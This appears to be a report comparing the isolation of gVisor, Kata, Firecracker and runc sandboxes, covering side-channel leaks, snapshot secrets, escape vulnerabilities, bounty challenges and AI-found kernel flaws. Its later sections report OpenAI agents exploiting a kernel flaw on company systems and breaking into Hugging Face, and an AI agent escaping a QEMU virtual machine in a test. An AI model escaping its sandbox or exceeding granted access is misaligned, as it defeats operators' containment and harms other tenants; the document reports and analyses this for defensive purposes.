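Weissman and colleagues ran published demonstrations of these attacks on a server with an Intel Skylake processor and Linux 5.10. They tested Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0 and found no difference between them. AWS's recommended defences at the time included turning off SMT, separating the kernel's page tables from those of programs, and several protections against Spectre.

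| Attack | What it exploits | Result with Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT | Wrong guesses about whether a branch will run | Leaked between guests, even when they took turns on one thread |
| Spectre-BTB | Wrong guesses about where a jump will lead | Leaked between guests on neighbouring threads, but not when they shared one thread |
| Spectre-RSB | Wrong guesses about where a function will return | No leak |
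| Spectre-STL | Reads that run ahead of an earlier write | Leaked only within one process, so not a route between guests |
| Medusa (MDS) | The buffer that combines writes | Leaked between guests, and turning off SMT alone stopped only one combination |
| RIDL and TAA (MDS) | Other buffers in the core | Turning off SMT stopped most variants, and two needed buffer clearing |

The researchers simulated turning SMT off by making both guests share one thread. Their detailed results show that Spectre-PHT still leaked between guests in this arrangement, but Spectre-BTB no longer did. Their summary nevertheless lists Spectre-BTB among the attacks that work despite all of AWS's recommended defences.

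One Medusa variant leaked between Firecracker guests but not between ordinary processes on the same machine. The researchers thought the extra layer of address translation was the likely reason. Linux can stop this variant by clearing the CPU buffers when it switches to untrusted code. Most distributions do so by default, but AWS's recommendations did not mention it, so an operator could follow them and still be exposed.

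The study found less risk to the host. Linux adds defenses when a guest starts and stops running, and the researchers judged that these probably protected the host kernel from Spectre.

The researchers ran these tests in a laboratory, using victim programs that suited the attacks, and did not steal a real customer's secret. They turned off address randomisation to make the Spectre tests between guests easier. AWS planned to update its recommendations. According to the paper, AWS Lambda already ran with SMT off, which helps against most of the RIDL variants but would not have stopped Spectre-PHT by itself.

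The researchers tested an old machine and kept its microcode, the processor's internal software, at an old version because an update would have disabled a feature that some of the attacks needed. They also suspected that Spectre-BTB worked only because a Linux bug switched off a protection between neighbouring threads. Newer Intel processors block many data-sampling attacks in hardware, and recent kernels with KVM support turn on protections between guests by default, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls*. Current hardware is therefore unlikely to have every leak in the table, but Spectre has proved harder to remove than the data-sampling attacks.

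### A key stolen on a live cloud

*L1TF Reloaded* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that these attacks matter outside the laboratory. The team tested Google's and Amazon's clouds with both companies' permission. They combined a Spectre-like weakness in KVM with L1TF, a flaw in older Intel processors that lets a guest read whatever is in the core's fastest cache. The attacker rents a virtual machine with two virtual processors on one core. One virtual processor makes the host's kernel speculatively load a secret into the cache, and the other reads it.

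On Google's cloud, the attack found another virtual machine on the same host, located its web server and stole the server's private encryption key. It required no prior knowledge of the victim. Of 28 attempts on six hosts, 25 succeeded, taking 14.2 hours on average. The attack also succeeded in all ten attempts on a host with heavy disk, network and memory traffic. It read about one byte a second, often wrongly, so the researchers kept checking the results against the expected structure of the data.

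On AWS, the same attack could list the other virtual machines on the host but not read their memory. AWS removes guests' memory from the main map that the host kernel uses to reach physical memory, so KVM could not speculatively load it through that map. This may be one of the additional measures, not listed in the paper, that AWS mentioned to Weissman and colleagues. The attacks ran for weeks, and neither company noticed them.

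The researchers rented entire hosts, so no real customer's data was at risk. Both companies had confirmed that these hosts had the same configuration as shared ones. The targets were ordinary cloud virtual machines, not Firecracker or Kata. The same attack might work from a Firecracker or Kata guest on an affected processor, because the weak code was in KVM, but the researchers did not report testing this.

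The researchers prepared a small Linux patch for the KVM weakness and expected it not to reduce performance. They do not consider such patches a lasting solution, because nobody has a reliable way to find all the similar code in a kernel.

### VMScape and other attacks since 2025

VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), published by ETH Zurich researchers in September 2025, targets the VMM instead of the host kernel. The guest influences the processor's branch predictions, causing the processor to mispredict when the VMM runs on the same core. According to the paper's abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, the attack leaked 32 bytes a second from an unmodified QEMU on an AMD Zen 4 processor. It could expose the key QEMU uses to encrypt a guest's disk.

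Linux already cleared the predictor when it switched between processes. But a VMM can start running after its guest stops without a process switch, so the predictor was not cleared, according to *VMSCAPE* in the Linux kernel documentation. Linux now clears the predictor before the VMM resumes, and skips this step if control returns to the guest without the VMM running. The abstract describes the overhead as small in common situations.

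VMScape affects all AMD Zen processors up to Zen 5. The Linux kernel's list also includes older Intel processors and many recent ones, from Alder Lake onward, though SecurityWeek's *VMScape* mentions only the older ones. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) describes the affected processors as those that rely on software to prevent this kind of attack. Intel worked with Linux's developers on the fix.

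The published exploit works against QEMU on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Kata can use QEMU, so an unpatched Kata host may have been exposed, but the public accounts mention no test of Kata or Firecracker. According to an explanation relayed by Solar Designer, Xen, an alternative to KVM, was not affected because it handles guest requests less directly, whereas a request under KVM often makes the VMM run immediately on the same processor. Firecracker also uses KVM, so it could face the same problem, though an attacker would still need to find suitable code in Firecracker and data worth stealing.

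A Firecracker process may hold less worth stealing, because it serves a single guest and an attacker with root in that guest can already read most of what the process holds. In Kata, the attacker's program usually runs in a container and does not control the guest kernel. The kernel documentation warns that such a program may be able to use the VMM to attack the guest's kernel, even if the VMM itself has no secrets.

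Researchers also look for unknown leaks by running large numbers of test programs and checking whether data crosses a boundary. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) reports four new leaks found this way, including one between virtual machines on Zen 4. The researchers tested processors rather than particular sandboxes. They did not know the cause of the Zen 4 leak when they wrote the paper, but AMD had already supplied mitigations.

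Comparisons of sandbox products often leave out side channels. *AI Code Sandboxes*, from June 2026, excludes them on the assumption that one operator runs all the code on the machine and is mainly concerned with what an AI model's code might do. The exclusion is reasonable for a company with its own servers and no secrets in neighbouring sandboxes, but not for a service where one customer's agent may share a machine with another customer's keys.

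### Identifying a program by processor frequency

A processor speeds up when it has work to do and slows down when idle. Linux publishes the current frequency of each core and updates it about every 10 milliseconds. Dipta and colleagues used these readings to identify which container image was running. They recorded the readings 100 times per image, for 40 seconds each time, and trained a neural network to recognise the patterns.

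| Sandbox | Images | Correctly identified | Attacker's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 126 | 84.5% | Another container or program on the host |
| gVisor | 126 | 71.2% | An ordinary user account on the host |
| Firecracker | 126 | 73.0% | An ordinary user account on the host |
| Kata with QEMU and AMD's memory encryption | 107 | 79.1% | Root on the host |

Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The 84.5% figure came from a different processor, but accuracy for ordinary containers was still 83.0% on the type of processor used for gVisor and Firecracker. Extra isolation therefore made the patterns somewhat harder to recognise but did not hide them.

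By default, a program in a Docker container can read the frequency of every core, so one customer could spy on another. Programs in gVisor and Firecracker cannot read it, so for those sandboxes the researchers assumed that the attacker was a cloud provider employee with limited access to the host. The study does not show one Firecracker or gVisor customer identifying another customer's program.

The attack identifies only the image, not the data inside it, and recognises only images from its training set. Knowing that a neighbour runs a particular database could still help an attacker choose a known flaw to exploit, and in tests on 25 images the method could tell versions of the same image apart 81% of the time. It works best when each container has its own core. In the ordinary-container tests, accuracy fell to 42.7% when two containers ran on neighbouring threads of one core.

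The simplest defence is to let only root read the frequency, which stops attacks from containers and ordinary accounts but not from an administrator. Adding random work to disguise the pattern cut the attack's accuracy to 9%, but it recovered to 50% once the researchers retrained the network on the disguised patterns. Watching for programs that repeatedly read the frequency worked better. It detected the attack every time in the researchers' tests and slowed other programs by 1.8% on average.

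### Shared copies of identical memory

Many guests on one host load the same operating system and libraries. To save memory, Linux can find identical pages, keep one copy, and let several guests share it. If a guest tries to change a shared page, Linux first makes a private copy for that guest, so no guest can alter another's data.

Making the copy slows the write, which can reveal what another guest has in memory. An attacker can fill a page with data that another guest may hold, such as part of a particular version of a library, wait for Linux to look for duplicates, and then write to the page. If the write is unusually slow, another guest probably had the same page. Sharing also makes cache attacks more precise, because attacker and victim use the same physical memory. Dipta and colleagues cite research that used deduplication to recover AES encryption keys from a neighbouring user.

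Weissman and colleagues note that Firecracker's guide for production hosts recommends turning page merging off. The host then needs more memory for the same number of guests, which weakens one of the reasons for using small virtual machines. An operator could leave page merging on for guests that belong to the same customer, but only if none of them holds data that must be kept secret from the others.

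### Snapshots that start with the same secrets

A service can start many sandboxes from one snapshot. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, explains that copies of a Firecracker guest begin with the same memory and processor register values. This is a problem for values that should be unique or unpredictable, such as database keys and random numbers.

Most programs get random numbers from a generator that calculates each number from a hidden internal state. *#snapsafety*, the summary of a 2024 FOSDEM talk, warns that two copies of a guest restored from a snapshot can produce the same numbers if their generators have the same state. If both copies create an encryption key or a login token, they may create the same one. A hostile customer who receives one copy could read the generator's state in their own memory and predict the numbers in another customer's copy. This would not require a side channel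 or a failure of the barrier between the guests. The attacker could also find a password that was in memory when the operator took the snapshot.

Early Firecracker documentation advised against using snapshots in production without a way to keep secrets unique. The Linux kernel's random number generator is now fairly safe because, according to Firecracker's documentation, it mixes in timing data and, on many processors, numbers from a hardware source, so copies do not return identical results. Newer Firecracker versions provide VMGenID, a device with a 128-bit number that changes whenever a virtual machine starts from a snapshot. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, guest software can respond to the change by reseeding its random number generators and replacing identifiers. Linux has supported the device since version 5.18.

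Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* does not try to protect programs that keep their own random number generator, so the risk remains for them. AWS tells customers who use snapshots on Lambda MicroVMs to choose cryptographic libraries that draw on the kernel's generator, and supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Developers can avoid much of the problem by creating keys and loading passwords only after a copy has started. The public advice describes the danger but does not report an attack that used it. The advice applies to any sandbox started from a saved copy, not only to Firecracker.

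### What the defences cost

An older copy of Firecracker's production guide strongly recommends turning off SMT on hosts with several customers. Weissman and colleagues say this can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, so the same machine may serve 30% fewer customers. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for containers, recommends turning SMT off on affected Intel processors if the host runs untrusted virtual machines without another defence, or untrusted code outside a virtual machine. The second condition covers ordinary containers and gVisor's default set-up.

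Core scheduling leaves SMT on but lets two threads share a core only if they don't need to be isolated from each other, for example because they belong to the same guest. Hertogh and colleagues found that when one of a guest's threads enters the host's kernel, the guest's other thread can keep running on the same core and read what the kernel leaves in the cache. Linux could force both threads to leave the guest together, but this is slow, and neither Google nor AWS did it on the machines the researchers tested.

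If each customer has a dedicated host, an attacker has no other customer's data to read from the processor. The provider loses the savings from sharing machines, which would be especially costly for services that run thousands of short tasks. A dedicated host also does not protect the host itself from attack, or the customer's sandboxes from one another. An operator who runs only one virtual machine on a host can recover some performance by turning off Linux's protections between guests, since there is no other guest to protect.

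gVisor leaves these defences to the host, though gVisor's developers think it may hinder attacks that need direct access to the host's system calls. They tell operators to keep the host's kernel and firmware up to date. They also doubt that a virtual machine necessarily does better, and the Medusa variant that worked only between Firecracker guests supports them. So does L1TF. Linux can protect against it by writing harmless addresses into the unused entries of a program's page tables, but a virtual machine controls its own page tables, so its kernel can simply leave that protection out. An operator who moves from gVisor to Firecracker gets a different barrier against software flaws but still needs the same protections for the processor.

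## How often escapes have happened, compared with ordinary containers

Attackers have broken out of ordinary containers in real attacks, often helped by careless settings. As of early December 2026, no public report describes an attacker breaking out of a victim's gVisor, Kata or Firecracker sandbox. The difference is much smaller for published flaws and laboratory escapes, particularly since the start of 2026.

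### Escapes through runc

runc works as root on the host while it handles files that a container may control. Most of its serious flaws arise from that combination.

The best-known escape flaw in ordinary containers is CVE-2019-5736, which runc's maintainers disclosed in February 2019. A container could overwrite the host's copy of runc while runc was starting a program inside it. The attacker's code then ran as root on the host the next time someone started a container there. The attacker needed root in a container or control of its image. runc now protects its program file before it enters a container.

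In 2021 Avrahami, who had attacked Kata the year before, used this flaw to escape from a container on Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, which still used a version of runc from 2016. Avrahami then took control of a cluster that ran other customers' containers. The fix had been public for more than two years.

CVE-2024-21626, disclosed in January 2024, was a flaw in runc, which left a host directory open while it started a container. A container whose working directory pointed to that open directory could reach the host's files, and an attacker could supply an image with that setting. runc 1.1.12 fixed the flaw.

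In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. runc shields sensitive files under /proc by mounting harmless ones over them. An attacker who swapped links at the right moment could make runc mount or write to the wrong file, and possibly take control of the host. The attacker had to be able to set a container's mounts or supply the file used to build an image. No attacks were known at the time of disclosure, and versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 contain the fixes.

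A hostile program cannot exploit most of these flaws from inside a container that somebody else configured. The same is true of Kata's annotation flaws, so a fair comparison has to treat both groups the same way.

An earlier runc flaw, a 2021 race in which a link changed while runc was mounting a directory, also affected gVisor. According to gVisor's *Security Record*, a list of serious flaws that its developers maintain, runsc prepares a container's files in a similar way and needed a patch too. Replacing the kernel did not protect gVisor because the flaw was in this preparation. The developers add that a virtual machine would not have prevented the problem either.

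### Escapes through the shared kernel

runc is a small program. The Linux kernel is far larger, and an ordinary container depends on all the parts of it that its system calls can reach. The relevant flaws are mostly local privilege escalations, which let a program that already runs on a machine become root there.

gVisor's list gives a rough idea of how often such flaws appear. It draws on the security bulletins for Google's managed Kubernetes service, and most entries could let a program in an ordinary pod take over the machine that runs it. The list has 17 entries for 2022, 13 for 2023, 20 for 2024 and 28 for 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 for that year, a pace of about 42 a year. Some entries only crash the machine, and a few concern other software. Even so, an operator of ordinary containers in 2025 had a serious flaw to patch about twice a month.

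One example from 2026 is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), the page-cache flaw that did not affect E2B's sandboxes. Another is GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), a use-after-free in the code behind futexes, the locks that programs use to coordinate their threads. Almost every modern program needs futexes, so blocking the system call that provides them is impractical. gVisor's developers classify GhostLock as defended, because the Sentry handles the workload's futex calls itself. An attacker who already controlled the Sentry might still reach the flaw, depending on which futex operations the Sentry's filter permits.

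A third flaw, CVE-2026-53362, has the clearest record of use. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* that OpenAI's agents exploited it to gain higher privileges on the company's systems. CISA has added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which also includes older Linux flaws that can help an attacker leave a container, such as Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), CVE-2022-0185 and CVE-2024-1086. A listing means that someone has exploited the flaw, but not necessarily from inside a container, so these entries can't be used to count container escapes.

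### Attacks that needed no flaw

Many attacks on containers exploit no bug. In 2020 the security company Intezer described Doki, malware whose operators searched the internet for Docker control interfaces that anyone could use. They used Docker's normal features to start a container with access to the host's entire file system, then changed the host's scheduled tasks so that the host ran their code.

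Installing gVisor or Kata on those machines would have made little difference, because someone who controls Docker can choose the runtime and the shared directories, and could have selected runc. These attacks still count when measuring how often containers fail, but they provide almost no evidence about the relative strength of each runtime's isolation.

A stronger barrier does help against milder mistakes. If an operator gives a Kata container full privileges without sharing any host directory or device with it, the container can take over the guest but must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host. Under runc, the same setting usually gives the container control of the host.

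### The counts

| Software | Published CVEs | Attacker starts inside and runs code on the host | Attacker starts inside and affects the host in another way | Strongest public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 9 | 1 | 1, if the attacker already controls the Sentry, and 1 unclear | Code that overwrites host files, through a 2018 flaw with no CVE |
| Kata | At least 13 | 2 | 3 | Root on the host, in a laboratory |
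| Firecracker | 5 | None shown, though 2 might allow it in the Firecracker process | None | Root on the host in a laboratory and a memory leak on a live service, both through Linux |
| runc | More than a dozen | At least 6, most of which need a hostile image or configuration | Not counted | Escape on a live service |

"Inside" here includes a hostile image but not the power to write a pod's specification.

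The gVisor row depends on how one sorts the nine CVEs that stack.watch listed by November 2026:

| Furthest effect | CVEs |
|---|---|
| Code execution on the host | CVE-2026-96812 |
| Renamed host files, for an attacker who already controls the Sentry | CVE-2018-16359 |
| Access to restricted files, possibly the host's | CVE-2025-2713 |
| Code execution in the Sentry | CVE-2026-95702 |
| Access to other processes' memory in the same sandbox | CVE-2018-19333 |
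| A crashed sandbox | CVE-2018-20168 and CVE-2023-7258 |
| Predictable or traceable values in network packets | CVE-2024-10026 and CVE-2024-10603 |

Of the nine flaws, only CVE-2026-96812 is an escape by gVisor's own definition. A less strict count would add the rename flaw and the unclear one, for a total of three.

Of Kata's 13 vulnerabilities, two (CVE-2020-2026 and CVE-2026-47243) let a guest run code on the host. Three others let an attacker inside a guest disable the host, change the image from which later guests start, or get the host's own disk attached to a guest. Two require an attacker who can write a pod's specification. Two more affect only the guest, and the remaining four matter only for confidential containers, where the host is treated as the attacker.

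Both of the table's demonstrations against Firecracker come from PwnEscape and the work that followed it, not from any of Firecracker's five CVEs. Which project owned the bug would matter to an operator trying to fix it, but hardly to a customer whose sandbox had failed that way.

### The search for real attacks

The advisories and database entries for these flaws report no attack on a victim. The Hacker News noted in October that PwnEscape was not in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

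The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face should not count as a microVM escape without evidence of one. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) instead describes a route that used flaws in Artifactory, a store for software packages, and network access the agents already had.

It is debatable how reassuring this lack of reports is. An attacker who escapes has good reason to hide it, and some escapes leave few traces. The November attack on Firecracker left the virtual machine running normally, and neither Google nor AWS noticed the weeks of side-channel attacks by Hertogh and colleagues. A provider that did notice an attack might fix the problem without announcing it.

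Attackers do get caught using Linux privilege flaws, and some of those cases reach CISA's catalogue. If criminals had been escaping from microVMs regularly, somebody would probably have published at least one case by now. Such attacks are more likely rare than unreported, because attackers have easier options, such as a stolen password or an open network path, that often get them what they want.

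### Prizes for breaking out

Public challenges provide better evidence than silence, because skilled people have a reason to try and to report the result.

Vercel's challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026, with rewards of up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total. Researchers could attack the Firecracker microVM or the host's network controls. Vercel assumed they already had root in the container and full control of the guest kernel, and did not pay for getting from container root to kernel control. Researchers had to demonstrate the effect on a live sandbox; source code analysis alone did not qualify.

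According to Yibelo, PwnEscape was the only Critical finding in the final tally. Yibelo also submitted a separate report on escaping the network restrictions. Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, reported that Vercel paid the full $50,000 for PwnEscape. Vercel had reserved that amount for flaws that could expose another customer's data, but Antipov notes that the payment does not prove that anyone reached such data.

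The challenge's one Critical finding in two weeks can be read as evidence for or against Firecracker's security. Firecracker's own code held up against outsiders who could attack it as root in the guest, but one team needed only three days to find a way past it through Linux. The challenge was also short, and its top award was a fifth of what Google pays for a full escape from KVM, so a researcher who already had such an exploit might have kept it for Google or sold it elsewhere.

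Google's two programmes offer a way to compare kernels with virtual machines. kernelCTF, which grew out of an earlier programme called kCTF, pays for working exploits that an unprivileged user can run against Linux. Google had received 42 exploits by June 2023, and about 60% of them used io_uring, a request queue that Firecracker's system call filter permits.

kvmCTF is the programme that paid $250,000 for Kim's Januscape exploit. Two months before that flaw became public, *Dirty Frag*, a sandbox vendor's forum post from May 2026, noted that researchers had publicly demonstrated only one guest-to-host escape. Yibelo's team had also studied the shadow MMU for kvmCTF before it turned to PwnEscape.

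The gap between forty-two and a handful fits the view that a virtual machine is much harder to escape than an ordinary container, but it is not a measured ratio. kvmCTF opened only in 2024, and it covers flaws in KVM itself, so an escape through QEMU, virtiofsd or the host's network code would not count.

### The same exploit against different barriers

The *Dirty Frag* post describes a test of one Linux exploit in several kinds of sandbox. The exploit uses a kernel flaw, also called Dirty Frag, that lets an attacker corrupt cached files. In the Firecracker microVM, the attacker started with more privileges than in the container but damaged only the guest's own cache and could not reach the host.

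The vendor suggests asking a provider whether code that becomes root in a sandbox can reach the host, and treating "as long as we're patched" as a bad answer. Since PwnEscape, that answer also applies to Firecracker. Firecracker and ordinary containers differ in how many flaws an operator has to patch, and how quickly.

Geiger (2026) tested three differently protected pods for Red Hat in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*. The protections included OpenShift sandboxed containers, Red Hat's product based on Kata, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents. Red Hat says the Kata-based product confines kernel exploits but does not filter network traffic, while OpenShell can stop an agent from sending data out but cannot stop a kernel exploit. Red Hat sells one of the two products, but the distinction between confining exploits and filtering traffic applies to any sandbox. A virtual machine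 with unrestricted internet access does little for a company whose main worry is an agent leaking its source code.

Tests like these show that a sandbox blocks attacks on the kernel it replaced. Every exploit in them targets ordinary Linux, so the designs of gVisor and microVMs should almost guarantee that they pass. A persuasive test would give equally skilled teams the same time and money to attack gVisor, Kata and Firecracker directly, but nobody appears to have published one.

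### What distorts the counts

An escape rate cannot be calculated because no provider publishes how many hostile programs its sandboxes have contained. AWS Lambda handles trillions of calls a month, but nearly all of them run code from customers who are not trying to escape.

The vulnerability counts aren't directly comparable either, because each project decides differently what deserves a CVE. By default, gVisor doesn't assign one to a flaw whose effects stay within one sandbox. That rule would exclude at least four of the nine flaws above: the two crashes, the shared-memory flaw and control of the Sentry. All four received CVEs anyway, so gVisor's total includes flaws its policy would leave out and omits an unknown number of similar ones.

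Since February 2024, Linux kernel developers have assigned their own CVEs, and they give one to almost any fix that might affect security. The kernel now gets thousands a year, most of which have nothing to do with containers. NanoVMs, which sells a competing kind of isolation, tried to count container flaws but found it hard even to search for them, because Docker and Kubernetes each assign their own CVEs, other runtimes have separate lists, and "container" has other meanings in vulnerability records. NanoVMs concluded that most container problems come from the runtimes, not the kernel. gVisor chose different things to count, and its list is mostly Linux kernel flaws.

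Firecracker's total depends most on where flaws are filed. PwnEscape and Januscape are Linux flaws, so they aren't among its five. Kata's total also leaves out flaws in QEMU, and in virtiofsd while it was part of QEMU. The projects' own totals make Kata look like the weakest of the three and Firecracker the strongest. That order may be right, but part of the gap exists because Kata's maintainers also publish CVEs for risky defaults and for attacks by the host.

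Some fixes never get a CVE, including Firecracker's fix for guests that kept access to removed memory and gVisor's fix for Horn's 2018 race.

Researchers have also had different reasons and opportunities to test these systems. runc is the standard way to start a container and has attracted researchers for a decade, and there is a $250,000 prize for breaking KVM. gVisor is harder to test on a live service because, according to Perot and Chen, nearly all large technology companies use it internally, but only Google, DigitalOcean and Modal sell general-purpose computing that runs on it. Outsiders can still download gVisor and attack it on their own machines. gVisor had no CVEs between 2019 and 2023, which could mean that the code was sound or that few people were looking for flaws.

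### Is gVisor as secure as a virtual machine?

Perot and Chen call gVisor's security "empirically-equivalent" to that of virtual machines, linking to the *Security Record*. The August 2026 copy has 109 entries. gVisor's developers class 105 of them (96%) as defended, meaning that the flaw would not have let a program escape gVisor. Of the other four, three required a patch to gVisor and one required a fix outside it.

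The 96% does not by itself support a claim about virtual machines. Most of the entries are flaws in parts of Linux such as packet filtering, traffic scheduling and io_uring. A program in gVisor does not call the host's version of these directly, but neither does a program in a virtual machine, which has a kernel of its own. Both should therefore do well on most of the list. Only five entries offer much basis for comparison:

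| Flaw | gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| runc race over links (2021) | Needed a patch | Would not have prevented it |
| Retbleed, a speculative execution flaw in processors | Needed a fix outside gVisor | Would not have prevented it |
| Mishandled links in hostile images, for containers with a GPU | Needed a patch | Would have prevented it |
| Access to other customers' data on shared NVIDIA GPUs | Needed a patch | Would have prevented it |
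| Januscape | Defended | Allowed an escape, where nested virtualization was on |

By this measure, gVisor failed four times and virtual machines three times. The two cases in which gVisor did worse than virtual machines both involve GPUs, which matters for anyone who runs AI models in it. To let a sandboxed program use a GPU, gVisor has to give it access to the host's GPU driver, which bypasses some of the protection of a separate kernel.

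The list has two weaknesses as evidence. gVisor's developers chose the entries and state that they are not comprehensive. More importantly, the list tracks threats from Google's Kubernetes bulletins, most of which are flaws in Linux, so it measures how well gVisor avoids bugs in other software and provides little evidence about gVisor's own flaws. Neither of gVisor's serious 2026 flaws was public when the August copy appeared.

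Neither gVisor nor virtual machines have a clearly better record once later flaws are counted. gVisor had one full escape, CVE-2026-96812, which affects hosts with CUSE enabled. Virtual machines had PwnEscape and CVE-2026-99312, and Kata's virtiofsd flaw affects one particular way of using them. These cases are too few, and involve too many special conditions, to establish that the two kinds of sandbox are equally secure, so "comparable so far" would describe them more fairly than "equivalent". But the cases are enough to reject the common assumption that a virtual machine always isolates better than gVisor, which seems to be the point Perot and Chen most wanted to make.

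The claim also doesn't distinguish between types of virtual machine. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* argues that Kata's isolation depends on which VMM the user picks, since the default is QEMU, which emulates many devices. Edera sells a rival product that does not use KVM, but it is right about this. gVisor could be safer than Kata with QEMU and virtio-fs but less safe than a Firecracker guest with two devices.

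### Whether AI has changed the rate

Of the 27 CVEs counted above for gVisor, Kata and Firecracker, 12 appeared in 2026, four in 2025, and only one in the four years before that. Some older Kata entries may be missing, but probably not enough to explain the increase. These totals exclude the five published attacks from a guest on the host kernel, which also date from 2026.

AI tools account for some of this, having helped researchers find PwnEscape and perhaps Firecracker's PCI flaw. In August 2026, an AI agent escaped three times from a QEMU virtual machine on a test computer, according to *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg's (2026) report for the security firm Trail of Bits.

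Firecracker has held up better against AI so far. Edera reports that in a later attempt on Firecracker, the agent did not escape but locked up the whole host through bugs in the kernel's virtualization code. In gVisor's terms this is HostDoS, which is still serious on a machine running other customers' sandboxes. Before its challenge, Vercel used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack its own sandbox. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape.

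Other causes contributed to the increase. Three of Kata's eight CVEs in 2026 concern confidential containers, a newer feature whose separate rules leave more room for mistakes. Another came from the new Rust runtime. Companies also began to run far more code from AI agents in these sandboxes, which gave researchers more reason to examine them. gVisor's count fell from three in 2025 to two in 2026, although the two were much more severe. Public credits rarely include whether a researcher used AI, so nobody can tell precisely how much each cause contributed.

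The effect on ordinary containers is easier to see. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system in which some agents search the Linux kernel's code for possible flaws and others analyse the results. The system then checks each flaw, assesses whether an attacker could exploit it and writes a patch. One run found 948 confirmed local privilege escalation flaws for $1.2 million in computing costs. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built a working exploit for each.

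That single run found almost nine times as many flaws as gVisor's developers had listed since 2016. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because not every privilege escalation works from a container with a default system call filter. Even if only one in ten worked, the run would have found about 95 ways out of an ordinary container, which is several years' worth at the earlier pace.

The same kernel flaws do much less against the three sandboxes. In gVisor, a program normally cannot reach the host's version of the faulty code. In a Firecracker guest, the attacker often already has root, so a flaw that grants root adds nothing. Kata is more exposed, because a kernel flaw can give a hostile program in a container root in the guest. Attacks such as the one through virtiofsd start from guest root, and getting it used to be a substantial obstacle. At $1,280 per exploit, operators of Kata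 should assume that a capable attacker can get it.

For now, AI has probably widened the gap between ordinary containers and sandboxes, although it has also made sandbox escapes more common. How long that lasts depends on which code people use AI to search next. KVM, the host's network code and the Sentry are all open source, so attackers can run automated searches of them as easily as defenders can.

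Defenders can use the results to remove flaws that have been in the code for years, so a high count in 2026 may lead to fewer escapes later if operators install the patches. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that people were already discussing a third of the 948 flaws in public, so attackers could have learned of them without an AI search. An operator who takes a month to restart hosts with a new kernel now leaves many more known flaws unpatched during that month than in earlier years. Microsoft's cloud once left a known flaw unpatched for more than two years.
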